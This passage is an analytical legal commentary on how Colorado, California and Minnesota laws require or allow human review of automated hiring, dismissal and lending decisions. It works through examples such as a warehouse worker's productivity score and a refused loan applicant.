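The October draft presumed that a tool's output had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw's main objection was that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion on independent grounds would trigger it, so in his view the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". He also argued that the presumption would remove the incentive to have people review decisions, and that it departed from the statute, which requires the output to actually affect the outcome.

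He is right that agreement proves little. Suppose a recruiter who never sees the scores rejects 80 of 100 applicants, and the software also fails 80. Even if the two judgments were unrelated, about 64 of her 80 rejections would match the software's. The overlap would normally be larger, because both assess the same CVs.

But this is also a reason to put the burden on the employer, which can find out what the recruiter read, how long she had and why she decided as she did. The attorney general cannot tell from a rejection and a low score whether she relied on the score. The adopted rebuttal evidence concerns those facts, so an employer with a real review can rebut the presumption, and the incentive that Crenshaw feared losing remains. The presumption also determines only whether the act applies. An employer that fails to rebut it must give applicants notices and, where commercially reasonable,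 human review on request, but the failure does not mean that the employer discriminated against anyone.

Crenshaw's complaint about simple rules is harder to answer. He asked the attorney general to exclude tools that only apply criteria people have set in advance, such as an "if-then" cut-off, because they exercise no discretion. The August draft instead covered such tools. In one of its examples, a grant programme turned down a home buyer because software had found her income to be above a $75,000 limit, and an employee then reviewed the decision. The software made no judgment about the buyer, but if it had used the wrong income figure, the act's disclosures would show her the error so that she could correct it.

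Consumer groups thought the draft rules were too easy on companies. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, submitted comments in October with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. They called the proposal a positive step but identified provisions that deployers could use "to evade responsibility owed to Coloradans". Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, made the same point at the attorney general's hearing.

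Employers could use the rebuttal for such evasion by having recruiters paste a standard sentence about "independent review" into every file. The reasonable-time requirement offers some protection, because a recruiter who closed 90 files in an hour would struggle to show that she had read them, but only if someone asks for the evidence. An employer that expects to rebut the presumption may decide that the act does not cover its tool and send no notice, and applicants cannot sue under the act to test that decision. Colorado could then have the same problem as New York City, where an employer's silence may mean that it uses no tool, that its recruiters really do decide, or that it is breaking the law.

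## Human confirmation before discipline or dismissal in California

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, requires a person to check certain decisions before an employer acts on them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. By contrast, California's privacy rules and Colorado's ADMT Act let an employer decide how much to involve a person, and the employer's duties depend partly on that choice.

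### Which tools, employers and decisions the act covers

The act regulates "automated decision systems", which the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) defines as computational processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The process must produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The definition excludes calculators, databases and security software such as firewalls.

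Employers may argue that the act's exclusion for calculators covers simple productivity tools. A program that only divides items packed by hours worked looks like a calculator, but software that also compares the result with a target and recommends a warning is much harder to exclude.

The act covers public and private employers. The employer-side law firm CDF Labor Law notes in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that the act sets no minimum number of workers. It does not protect independent contractors. A union and an employer can opt out only if their collective agreement explicitly waives the act, sets pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. A narrow exemption also covers systems needed to comply with federal law or contracts on aircraft development, defence and space.

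The human check applies only to discipline and dismissal, so software can still set pay, assign shifts or reject job applicants without one. Three bans apply more widely. An employer may not use a system to violate employment, safety or civil-rights law, to infer a protected trait such as religion, or to predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights.

### Relying "solely" and relying "primarily"

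An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. The act does not define "solely" or "primarily."

An employer relies solely on the system if its warehouse software sends a dismissal letter to anyone who misses a productivity target three weeks in a row. It relies primarily on the system if a manager dismisses the worker mainly because of the missed targets but also considers an earlier warning. If the manager dismisses the worker because two colleagues saw him stealing, and his productivity made no difference, the employer is not relying solely or primarily on the system and owes him no review or notice under the act.

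Many cases will be less clear, and the employer is the first to judge whether it relied primarily on the score. It has an incentive to call the score one factor among several, because then it does not have to assign a reviewer or send a notice. The act limits this by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once an enforcer shows that it used a system to make the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules.

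The burden-of-proof clause contains a drafting error. It begins by referring to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the legislature had removed deactivation (cutting a worker off from an app) from the rest of the act. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses someone for poor performance rather than as discipline. The argument is weak, because the same sentence of the clause later mentions termination decisions.

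### The human check, step by step

When an employer relies primarily on a system's output, the act requires the following:

1. *Choose a reviewer.* The employer must direct "a human" to corroborate the decision. The reviewer needs no particular training or seniority and may even be the manager who wants the dismissal.
2. *Check the evidence.* The reviewer can use the data behind the output or "other relevant corroborating or supporting information". The act's examples are managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews.
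3. *Drop an output that fails the check.* If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision.
4. *Notify the worker.* When the employer announces the decision, it must give the worker a separate notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. It must also name a contact, explain the right to a description of the data, and state that retaliation is illegal.
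5. *Describe the data on request.* The worker can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used.

The "or" in the second step means the reviewer does not have to gather anything from outside the system. CDF Labor Law's advice to employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, files and interviews is sensible, but it goes further than the text requires.

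The reviewer's job description is vague, but under the third step the employer may not use a score she concludes is misleading, even if her boss disagrees. The employer can still dismiss the worker on other evidence.

The worker might hear nothing until the employer has decided. She has no right to correct the data beforehand or to appeal afterwards, and the employer does not have to tell her what the reviewer read.

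### A warehouse worker with a low productivity rate

Amazon's Baltimore warehouse shows why the power to override an automated system may achieve little. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that an Amazon lawyer told federal labour officials in 2018 that the company's system generated productivity warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the system. Between August 2017 and September 2018, it dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at the site, which had about 2,500 workers. If a California employer relied primarily on such a system, having someone who could override a dismissal would not be enough, because someone would have to corroborate each one.

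Suppose a California warehouse expects its workers to pick 90 items an hour. Its software reports that Rosa picked 78 an hour last week, her third week below target, and recommends dismissing her. The scanner data show 2,808 items in 36 hours of picking.

The software's arithmetic was correct, so a reviewer who repeats the calculation will get 78 again. But the supervisor's log shows that a conveyor broke down for four hours, and a new colleague confirms that Rosa spent two more hours training him. Her scanner stayed logged in to picking throughout those six hours. Over the 30 hours when she could pick, her rate was 93.6 items an hour, which is above the target. Because the software's output was incomplete, the warehouse may not use it to dismiss her.

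A careful reviewer would check the earlier weeks too, and look for other explanations:

| What the reviewer checks | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Raw scans and log-in times | Missing scans, or a colleague using Rosa's account |
| Supervisor's log and maintenance records | Breakdowns, training or other work that the scanner counted as picking time |
| Rates of people doing the same work | A target that makes no allowance for heavy or distant items |
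| Personnel file | A medical restriction or an agreed accommodation |
| Interviews with Rosa and her supervisor | Problems that nobody recorded |
| Break records and the quota Rosa was given | A quota that the employer could not lawfully enforce |

The last check matters because even accurate scanner data cannot establish whether a quota was lawful under a separate California law on warehouse quotas. The California Senate's *SB 7*, a committee analysis, explains that an employer may not punish a worker for missing a quota it never disclosed to her, or enforce one that leaves no time for meal and rest breaks or for following safety rules.

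It is uncertain whether the warehouse would comply with SB 947 by only repeating the calculation. The wording favours the employer, since it expressly allows the reviewer to use the data behind the output. The act's history also favours the employer, because the legislature deleted a requirement for an "independent investigation".

A better argument against relying on the calculation alone is that the reviewer could not use it to find out whether the rate was incomplete or misleading, which are two of the grounds for rejecting the rate. Another is that a decision based only on the output and the data behind it comes close to relying solely on the system, which the act forbids. The employer's position would be worse still if the reviewer only looked again at the 78 on her screen, because the act treats a score as output, not as evidence that the score is correct.

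An employer that has to prove it complied would therefore be wise to use at least one source besides the scanner. That would also help it meet the human-involvement test in California's privacy rules. SB 947 does not require a written record of the review, but without one the employer may struggle to show what the reviewer did. CDF Labor Law recommends using a trained reviewer and documenting the review.

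### Enforcement and penalties

California's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations, order temporary relief and sue. Public prosecutors can bring cases too. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the possible remedies.

The act itself does not let workers sue. "Only the government can enforce the laws," the law professor Robin Feldman told the Guardian, as quoted by SmarterArticles. If an employer failed to check 300 dismissals and each counted as one violation, the penalties would total $150,000. A large company could easily afford that, so reinstatement and damages are the greater threat.

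The government also has to find the violations because, as in New York City and Colorado, an employer that wrongly decides the rules do not apply sends the worker no notice.

### From SB 7 to SB 947

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. That bill would have regulated a wider range of employment decisions and required employers to tell workers about automated systems before using them. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, he agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers. But he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to even the most innocuous tools, and to the bill's limits on customer ratings, because he considered the ratings useful for rewarding good employees.

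Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both bills. SB 947 left out the earlier bill's advance notices, limits on customer ratings, and duty to notify job applicants. It added a rule that an employer may not use an output it cannot corroborate.

The legislature narrowed SB 947 further before passing it. An early draft would have let workers sue, but the bill had lost that provision by June 2026. The amendments in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show how much else changed over the summer:

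| | June 2026 draft | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions that need a human check | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
| Reviewer's task | Investigate independently and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, with the system's own data if she chooses |
| What the worker can request | A copy of up to 12 months of her data, with the output and the supporting evidence | A description of her data |
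| Predictions of workers' behaviour | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | Banned only as a way to punish workers for using their legal rights |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once an enforcer shows that it used a system |

Only the last change helps workers. Removing contractors and deactivation from the bill matters most to app-based workers, such as drivers whom a platform treats as independent contractors. Uber and Lyft were among the bill's registered opponents. The Assembly passed the final version 53 to 14, and the Senate passed it 28 to 10.

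### The unions' and employers' arguments

The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored the bill. In the committee's analysis, the federation and its allies cite a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé-writing site, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers, or about 12% of the total, let AI make final decisions without human input. The survey suggests that some of these decisions are fully automated, but it does not show how many were dismissals.

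The unions also argued that software-driven speed quotas had led Amazon warehouse workers to skip bathroom breaks and safety measures. SB 947 does little about that problem, because an employer can still dismiss a worker for missing a gruelling but lawful target once a reviewer confirms that she missed it. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center welcomed California's new workplace laws as a breakthrough, but told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there was "much more to be done".

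A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said it understood the concern about dismissals based solely on software, but argued that the bill went well beyond them. It objected that the bill covered low-risk tools and businesses of every size, would raise costs, and would expose small employers to expensive litigation over any mistake. It also warned that the bill would discourage developing tools that could reduce bias. After the signing, the employment lawyer Danielle Ochs told the Guardian that making employers jump through "10 hoops" for each tool was unrealistic.

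These objections are weaker against the final act than they were against SB 7. A scheduling tool requires no human check unless the employer uses it to discipline or dismiss someone, and workers cannot sue under the act over a faulty notice. The objection about small employers still applies, since a shop with five employees has the same duties as Amazon. But the check can be brief, and for Rosa it might involve reading the supervisor's log and having two short conversations.

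### Whether other states require human confirmation

According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other US state bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. Colorado's ADMT Act provides for human review only after an adverse decision, and neither Illinois's disclosure rule nor New York City's audit law requires a person to confirm the result.

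Other states may soon follow California. When Newsom signed SB 947, the president of the Massachusetts Labor Federation called on her state to act, in a statement released by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

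## Human review on request after an adverse decision

SB 947 requires a human check before an employer acts. Colorado's ADMT Act lets a company decide first, and a person who receives an adverse decision can then ask for someone to reconsider it. California's privacy regulation allows a similar appeal as one of two options, and Minnesota gives people a right to question a result, though not necessarily to a human. Under the Colorado, California and Minnesota laws, the person has to ask, and if she does not, a refusal that no one at the company has examined can stand.

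### A refused applicant's path through Colorado's procedure

Consider again the car-loan applicant who scored 150 when the lender's model required 200. Call her Elena, and suppose that she lives in Denver and applies to an online lender on 1 February 2027. The lender refuses her two days later because of her score, so the score materially influenced the decision and the act applies. The procedure has five steps:

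1. *Notice before use.* Before it scores Elena, the lender must tell her that it uses such software and how she can find out more. A prominent link on the application page is enough.
2. *Disclosure by 5 March.* Within 30 days of the refusal, the lender must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain her rights and how to request details such as the tool's name, its developer and the sources of her data.
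3. *Request for details.* If Elena asks for these details, the lender has 15 days to answer.
4. *Request for review.* Elena asks for a human reviewer on 8 March. The lender has 10 days, until 18 March, to confirm that it has her request.
5. *Review by 22 April.* The lender has 45 days to complete the review.

Colorado's act itself sets the 30-day limit. The other three deadlines come from the rules the attorney general adopted in November 2026, as Staney reports them. The dates above assume that each period runs from Elena's request. The 10-day and 45-day limits were already in the August draft, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

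Even if the lender meets every deadline, Elena could wait 78 days from the refusal to the end of the review. By then she may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and in a hiring case the employer would probably have filled the job. Seyfarth reports that the August draft would have required companies to suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible. That would help someone about to lose a bank account or a housing subsidy, but not Elena, because suspending a refusal does not give her a loan.

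Existing borrowers may benefit more. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules expressly define financial services to include both activities, which the August draft did not. A borrower whose lender uses software to reject her request for lower payments may therefore be able to ask for a review before she falls behind.

### What Elena needs to know to challenge the refusal

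A request for review is of little use to someone who does not know why the company refused her. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the draft rules from October 2026, graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. The act requires the company only to describe the decision and the tool's role and, on request, to give the types and sources of personal data. Elena would learn from a list of data types that the lender used her "credit history", but not that a missed payment lowered her score.

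The Colorado Department of Law's August draft went further, requiring companies to give the principal reasons for the outcome. It rejected a reference to "internal standards or policies" as too vague, much as Regulation B does. If a score was among the principal reasons, the company would have had to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. Elena would have learned that she scored 150 and that her card balances and a recent missed payment had lowered the score. The company would also have had to tell people what it had inferred about them, such as a job applicant's socioeconomic status, inferred from his address and past jobs.

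A company is not excused because it bought its software and does not know how it works. Under the August draft, an employer that could not explain how the tool influenced the decision would have failed to meet its disclosure duty, according to Fisher Phillips. The act requires developers to give their customers the information needed for these disclosures, along with instructions for human review.

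Federal credit law already requires the lender to send Elena a notice. Colorado lets the lender use that same notice to meet the state's requirement, as long as it contains everything the state requires. An ordinary federal notice does not have to mention software or a right to human review, so the lender would have to add both.

Elena can also ask how to correct her data, but the act limits correction to facts. If the missed payment belonged to someone with a similar name, she can have it removed. She cannot demand that the lender correct an opinion, a prediction or the score. She needs the human review to argue that the lender drew the wrong conclusion from accurate facts.

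### What counts as meaningful human review

The act's definition has five elements:

- *Authority.* The reviewer must have power to "approve, modify, or override" the decision. An employee who can only recommend a change to the credit department does not qualify, though the person who receives the recommendation might.
- *Primary evidence.* She must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". The act does not define this phrase, but it most naturally means the material from which the tool's inputs came. For Elena, that would include her bank statements, her payslips and the creditor's record of the missed payment.
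- *Training.* She must have training in how to conduct the review. The act sets no syllabus or number of hours.
- *No defaulting.* She must not "default to the system output". She may agree with the software, but she needs a reason of her own for doing so.
- *Information about the tool.* She must have enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors that produced it. The company does not have to show her source code or other trade secrets.

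The second and fourth elements are the main ones that distinguish this review from rereading the same screen. Suppose Elena sends a letter from the creditor confirming that the missed payment was not hers, and correcting the error raises her score by 23 points to 173, still below 200. A reviewer who closed the file for that reason alone would have corrected an input and then defaulted to the output. A meaningful review would require the reviewer to look at Elena's income, debts and payment record and decide whether they justify a loan. The reviewer could still refuse the loan, for example because the card balances leave Elena too little money for the monthly payments.

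The act's training requirement and its express rule against defaulting go beyond California's three-part test for human involvement, but the act does not require reviewers to overturn any particular share of decisions.

The act lets the company designate the reviewer and does not expressly exclude the person who made the original decision. The August draft put more weight on the independence of the review, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. An underwriter who refused Elena in February has a reason to uphold that refusal in April, so a company would be wise to choose someone else even if the rules don't require it.

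Missing information from a vendor is a greater risk for the company in human review than in disclosure. When the company tells Elena about the tool and its data, the act requires only as much detail as the developer has supplied, but the definition of meaningful human review contains no such allowance. If the developer never explained which factors matter most, the reviewer does not meet the fifth element, however carefully she reads the bank statements.

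### The limit on AI assistance

Staney also reports that AI "may not assist" in the review under the adopted rules. This restriction is meant to prevent a second automated decision, which Elena would have received if another model had assessed her appeal and an employee had approved the result.

The limit on assistance is harder to apply when the help is less obvious. A reviewer with 60 pages of bank statements might want a language model to summarise them. The act's definition of ADMT excludes tools that only summarise or organise information, and a company could argue that the limit should exclude them too. But a summary can omit a deposit that matters, and the reviewer's task is to consider the primary evidence. The company can avoid this dispute by giving the reviewer the statements themselves.

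Recalculating the score is another difficult case. After removing the missed payment, the lender would naturally run the model again. Nothing in the act stops it from correcting its records and making a new automated decision, but it is safer to treat that as separate from the review. If the new score passes the cut-off, the lender can approve the loan, and Elena may no longer want a review. If it doesn't, a person still has to review the refusal without relying on the new score.

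### When a review is "commercially reasonable"

The act gives Elena an opportunity for human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company can therefore decline some requests, and the legislature left the attorney general to clarify which ones. PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules do so.

The August draft listed factors for companies to weigh, none of them decisive alone. According to Seyfarth, they included how serious the harm to the person is, whether the company could reverse it, and how much a look at the primary evidence would be likely to add. Companies would also weigh their own size and capacity, the type of review, its cost and technical feasibility, and whether qualified reviewers are available. The draft also presumed that review was reasonable if the outcome severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need.

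These factors favour Elena. A car loan is not in itself a basic need, but a large lender employs people who can read a bank statement, and she has a document showing that one of the facts was wrong. A small charity would have a stronger case than the lender for refusing a review if its software had rejected an applicant for a nursing post because he had no licence, he admitted this, and the post had already been filled. A review would take staff time and could not change the result.

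The presumption applies only when the harm is both severe and irreversible. It may cover a family that loses its only realistic chance of a home, but probably not a tenant who has to pay a larger deposit. The tenant could still be entitled to a review under the ordinary factors.

Business groups objected to the rules as a whole. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banking and technology companies were among those that asked the attorney general in October to reconsider the rules, citing conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or for staged dates starting with the most important duties, including, in his view, human review. He also complained that the attorney general's office had published no figures on the cost of compliance.

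For a lender, the strongest practical objection is volume. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 Coloradans a year and each review takes 45 minutes:

| Share of refused applicants who ask | Reviews a year | Staff hours | Full-time reviewers (2,000 hours each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 750 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 7,500 | 3.75 |

A national lender could handle any of these volumes without much trouble, but no one yet knows which row is realistic, and a company has to hire and train reviewers before it finds out. Crenshaw's complaint about missing cost estimates is therefore fair. Volume alone is still a weak reason to refuse reviews, because a lender that automates 20,000 refusals has also saved the cost of having people make those decisions.

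Review on request can also lead to inconsistent decisions, which is a subtler problem. If a reviewer approves Elena with a score of 150, another applicant with the same score who didn't ask for a review is still refused. Applicants who know how to write a persuasive appeal will do better than those who don't. If that difference correlates with race or national origin, the lender may face the same suspicion of disparate treatment that loan officers' overrides create.

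The answer depends on why the reviewer changed the decision. If she found that the missed payment was not Elena's, she has not treated two equal applicants differently, because their true records differed. If she approved the loan because Elena seemed responsible, she may have treated equal applicants differently, and the lender needs written criteria for such exceptions and a way to compare them. Refusing all reviews would make the lender more consistent only by leaving every error in place. If a review exposes a fault in the model, such as misreading income from two part-time jobs, the lender can look for other applicants whom the fault affected, though the act does not require it to.

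A company is the first to decide what is commercially reasonable. If Elena disagrees, she can only complain to the attorney general, who alone can enforce the act.

### Decisions that Colorado's review right does not reach

An "adverse outcome" that a person can have reviewed includes an outright refusal and the loss or reduction of something the person already has. It also includes terms so much worse than those similar people receive that they are reasonably likely to limit or delay access. An applicant who must pay double the usual deposit could ask for a review on that ground.

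The act has special rules for several industries. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms and external data count as complying with the act in their insurance business, so a customer refused a policy by such an insurer cannot use the act to get a review. Hospitals and other organisations under the federal health-privacy law are largely exempt, but if they use a tool to decide who gets financial help with medical bills, they must tell patients how to request human review "where applicable". Neither exemption covers employment, so a nurse rejected for a job by a hospital's software has the same rights as any other applicant. Schools and universities may use their existing appeal procedures for student records if these let students request correction and reconsideration.

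The exclusion for fraud prevention could affect more people. The act does not treat activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, including identity checks, as consequential decisions. If a payments company's software freezes an account for suspected fraud, the customer probably has no right to a human review under the act, even if the freeze leaves her unable to pay rent. A detailed explanation could help real fraudsters, but a person could recheck the evidence without disclosing how the software works, and innocent customers have much to gain from such a check.

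Lenders have no comparable exemption from review. The provision that lets them combine notices does not remove Elena's right to ask for a person.

### California's opt-out and human appeal

California's privacy regulation gives a business two ways to comply if it uses automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) for a significant decision. It can let people opt out, in which case it must decide about them by some other process, or it can let them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Because the business chooses, an applicant who would rather opt out may have to let the software decide and then appeal.

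The notice before use is more detailed than Colorado's. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the business must explain what kind of output the tool produces, how the business uses it, what part a person plays, and how the business would decide about someone who opts out. A person can later ask what output the tool produced about her and how the business used it. An applicant preparing an appeal could use those answers to find an error.

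The reviewer who hears the appeal must meet requirements similar to the regulation's three-part test for human involvement. The business must make the appeal easy to submit and let the person add information for the reviewer to consider. It has 10 business days to confirm an appeal and 45 calendar days to answer, which it can extend to 90. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business must stop using the tool on their data within 15 business days.

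California has no "commercially reasonable" limit on the appeal. A business that finds appeals too expensive can offer the opt-out instead, but it cannot refuse both merely because of cost.

Appeals are usually much cheaper than reviewing every decision. Suppose a large property company scores 10,000 rental applications a year and rejects 6,000. To keep its tool outside the ADMT rules, it would need a qualified person to analyse all 10,000. If it offers appeals and 3% of the rejected applicants use them, it needs to review only 180, and the other 5,820 rejections stand without human involvement. A company that expects few appeals therefore has little reason to involve a person earlier, and the cost of human review may lead it to choose the kind of automation that the regulation covers.

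Many job applicants get neither an opt-out nor an appeal. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business does not have to offer either for a hiring or admission decision if it uses the tool solely to assess someone's ability to perform, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. Software that marks a bookkeeping test could qualify. Software that predicts whether an applicant will resign within a year is harder to fit into the exception, because a person can be good at a job and still leave it. A similar exception covers tools that assign work or set pay.

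The exception depends on whether the tool works and does not discriminate, and the employer is the first to judge both. An applicant who suspects that a test lowered her score because of a disability would want a person to review her answers, but the employer can deny her an appeal by concluding that the test meets both conditions. She would still have her rights under disability law. In Colorado, which has no such exception for hiring, she could request a review.

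California's rules also help few borrowers. The state's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial-privacy law covers, which includes most of what a consumer lender collects from an applicant. If Elena lived in Los Angeles, she would have to rely on federal credit law, which requires the lender to give reasons but not to reconsider.

### Minnesota's right to question a result

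Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since 31 July 2025, lets a consumer "question the result of the profiling" if a company profiles her in furtherance of a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The company must tell her the reason for the result and, if feasible, what she could have done, or could do in future, to get a different decision. She may review the data it used and, if the data was wrong, have it corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

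Neither Colorado nor California expressly requires the advice about future decisions. A rejected tenant might learn that the software would have accepted her with a guarantor, which is more useful than learning that her "risk profile" was too high. The right also applies when software did not make the decision alone, so a company cannot avoid it by having an employee confirm the result.

But Minnesota does not require a human reviewer. After correcting the tenant's income, the landlord could run the same model again and send her the new result. If the data was accurate, the landlord would have to explain the decision but not reconsider it. The Minnesota right therefore works well against factual errors but poorly against a model that weighs accurate data badly, for example by giving too much weight to a short rental history.

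The act also leaves out the people for whom an explanation might matter most. It does not cover anyone acting as a job applicant or employee, and it exempts banks, credit unions and data covered by federal financial-privacy law. It applies to most companies only if they handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Minnesotans a year, so many landlords are too small to be covered.

| | Colorado | California | Minnesota |
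|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Adverse outcome that a tool materially influenced | Significant decision by ADMT without adequate human involvement | Profiling in furtherance of a decision with legal or similar effects |
| Deadline | Disclosure in 30 days; confirm request in 10; finish review in 45 | Appeal: confirm in 10 business days, answer in 45 days, or 90 if extended. Opt-out: stop within 15 business days | Answer in 45 days, or 90 if extended |
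| Reviewer's powers | Approve, change or override the decision | On appeal, change or overturn the decision | No human reviewer required; company must re-evaluate if data was wrong |
| Main exceptions | Reviews that are not commercially reasonable; most insurance and health-care decisions; fraud prevention | Some hiring, admission, work-assignment and pay tools; most consumer-loan data; businesses below the size thresholds | Job applicants and employees; banks and credit unions; most smaller companies |

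## State civil-rights agencies and attorneys general

A company can use human review to keep a tool outside California's privacy rules, and people in Colorado will be able to request human review after a refusal. State anti-discrimination law gives human review no such formal role. As under Title VII, a recruiter's approval is at most evidence of how the decision was made.

These state laws matter more now that the EEOC has stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. Epstein Becker Green names eight states that have kept or expanded disparate-impact liability: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey and New York. Many of their statutes let both workers and state agencies sue.

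### California's rules cover tools that only advise

The California Civil Rights Council writes the regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), the state's employment discrimination statute, which generally covers employers with at least five workers. Its regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 October 2025, and the state's Civil Rights Department enforces them. Council members emphasised that they were adapting existing law rather than creating new law, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025).

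The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines an automated-decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, such as a job, a promotion or pay. Its examples include puzzle games that measure reaction time, software that searches CVs for particular terms, and tools that analyse a candidate's voice in an online interview. Spreadsheets and calculators fall outside the definition unless they make the decision.

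The word "facilitates" makes the definition of an automated-decision system under FEHA much broader than the one in California's privacy rules. The privacy rules probably don't cover the retailer's software, because the recruiter read Daniel's CV and interviewed him. The software is still an automated-decision system under FEHA, because its score helped her decide.

Her review does not protect the retailer from a discrimination claim either. Under the regulations, the entire screening process can be examined for discrimination, whatever "internal safeguards" the employer has adopted. In its *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), the council explained that an employer can be liable for a decision involving such a system just as it can for one made without the system's recommendation.

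Suppose the retailer had set the software to mark down anyone who graduated before 1990, and this lowered Daniel's score by 20 points. His age could then be a "substantial motivating factor" in the rejection, which is FEHA's test for disparate treatment. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The recruiter's own reason, that he could not reconcile two accounts, would still help the retailer. In *Harris v. City of Santa Monica* (2013), the California Supreme Court held that an employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway does not owe damages, although a court can order it to stop discriminating.

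For disparate impact, the regulations adopt the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, so California can probably keep using that rule even if the EEOC rescinds its own version. The business-necessity defence is the same as under Title VII.

Some discrimination happens before a human reviewer sees any applications. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gives the example of an advertising system that directs cashier jobs to women and taxi jobs to Black workers. The regulations cover such systems. A recruiter who reads every application carefully still can't consider people who didn't apply because they never saw the advertisement.

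### Where California comes closest to requiring a person

The regulations do not generally require human review, but two of their provisions are difficult to satisfy with software alone.

One provision concerns disabled applicants. A test must measure the skill it is meant to measure, not the applicant's disability. If a warehouse uses a reaction-time game and an applicant has a tremor, extra time may solve the problem. If no change would make the game fair, the employer may have to assess the applicant individually. Using an automated system "in the absence of additional process or actions" does not count as an individualized assessment. The provision does not require a person to take the additional step, but in practice it is hard to see who else would.

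The other provision concerns criminal records. Before an employer withdraws a job offer because of a conviction, it must make a "reasoned, evidence-based determination" that the conviction has a direct and adverse relationship with the job's duties. It has to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. If it still intends to withdraw the offer, it must:

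1. send the applicant a preliminary notice that identifies the conviction, with a copy of any report it used;
2. allow at least five business days for a reply, and five more if the applicant disputes the record and is gathering evidence;
3. consider the reply before making a final decision, and notify the applicant of the result.

This procedure comes before the final decision, so the applicant can correct a mistake while the job is still open. Elena, the borrower in Colorado, can correct one only after she has been refused.

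The council removed an earlier draft's ban on fully automated background checks, as the employment lawyers Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025) point out in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*. An employer may therefore let software search for convictions. It could also argue that software may carry out the assessment, since the sentence about "additional process" appears only in the disability rules. But a program that only compares convictions with a list of disqualifying offences would not consider an applicant's evidence that he had completed his parole and held a steady job for six years.

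### Testing for bias and keeping records

The regulations make testing for bias relevant in a discrimination case, but they do not list human approval as a defence. The parties can rely on evidence of "anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts", including the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the effort, its results, and the employer's response to them. The council's 2024 explanation mentioned such evidence only as part of an employer's defence, but the final wording also lets an applicant use the absence of testing against the employer.

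Lawyers have described this provision in different ways. Waddell and colleagues list testing among the things the rules require, but they write that the rules make it neither necessary nor sufficient. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* better describes the practical effect. An employer doesn't break the rules merely by failing to test its software, but it will have little evidence to show a court if the software rejects too many women. The article includes a warning that there may not yet be enough credible outside auditors, which leaves employers to check what testing their vendors do.

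An employer could present human review as a "similar proactive effort", but it would have to show how well the review worked. Suppose recruiters reread 2,000 automated rejections and reversed three, and a later test found that the software had wrongly rejected about 200 of those applicants. The review would then be evidence that the employer had a safeguard but that it failed.

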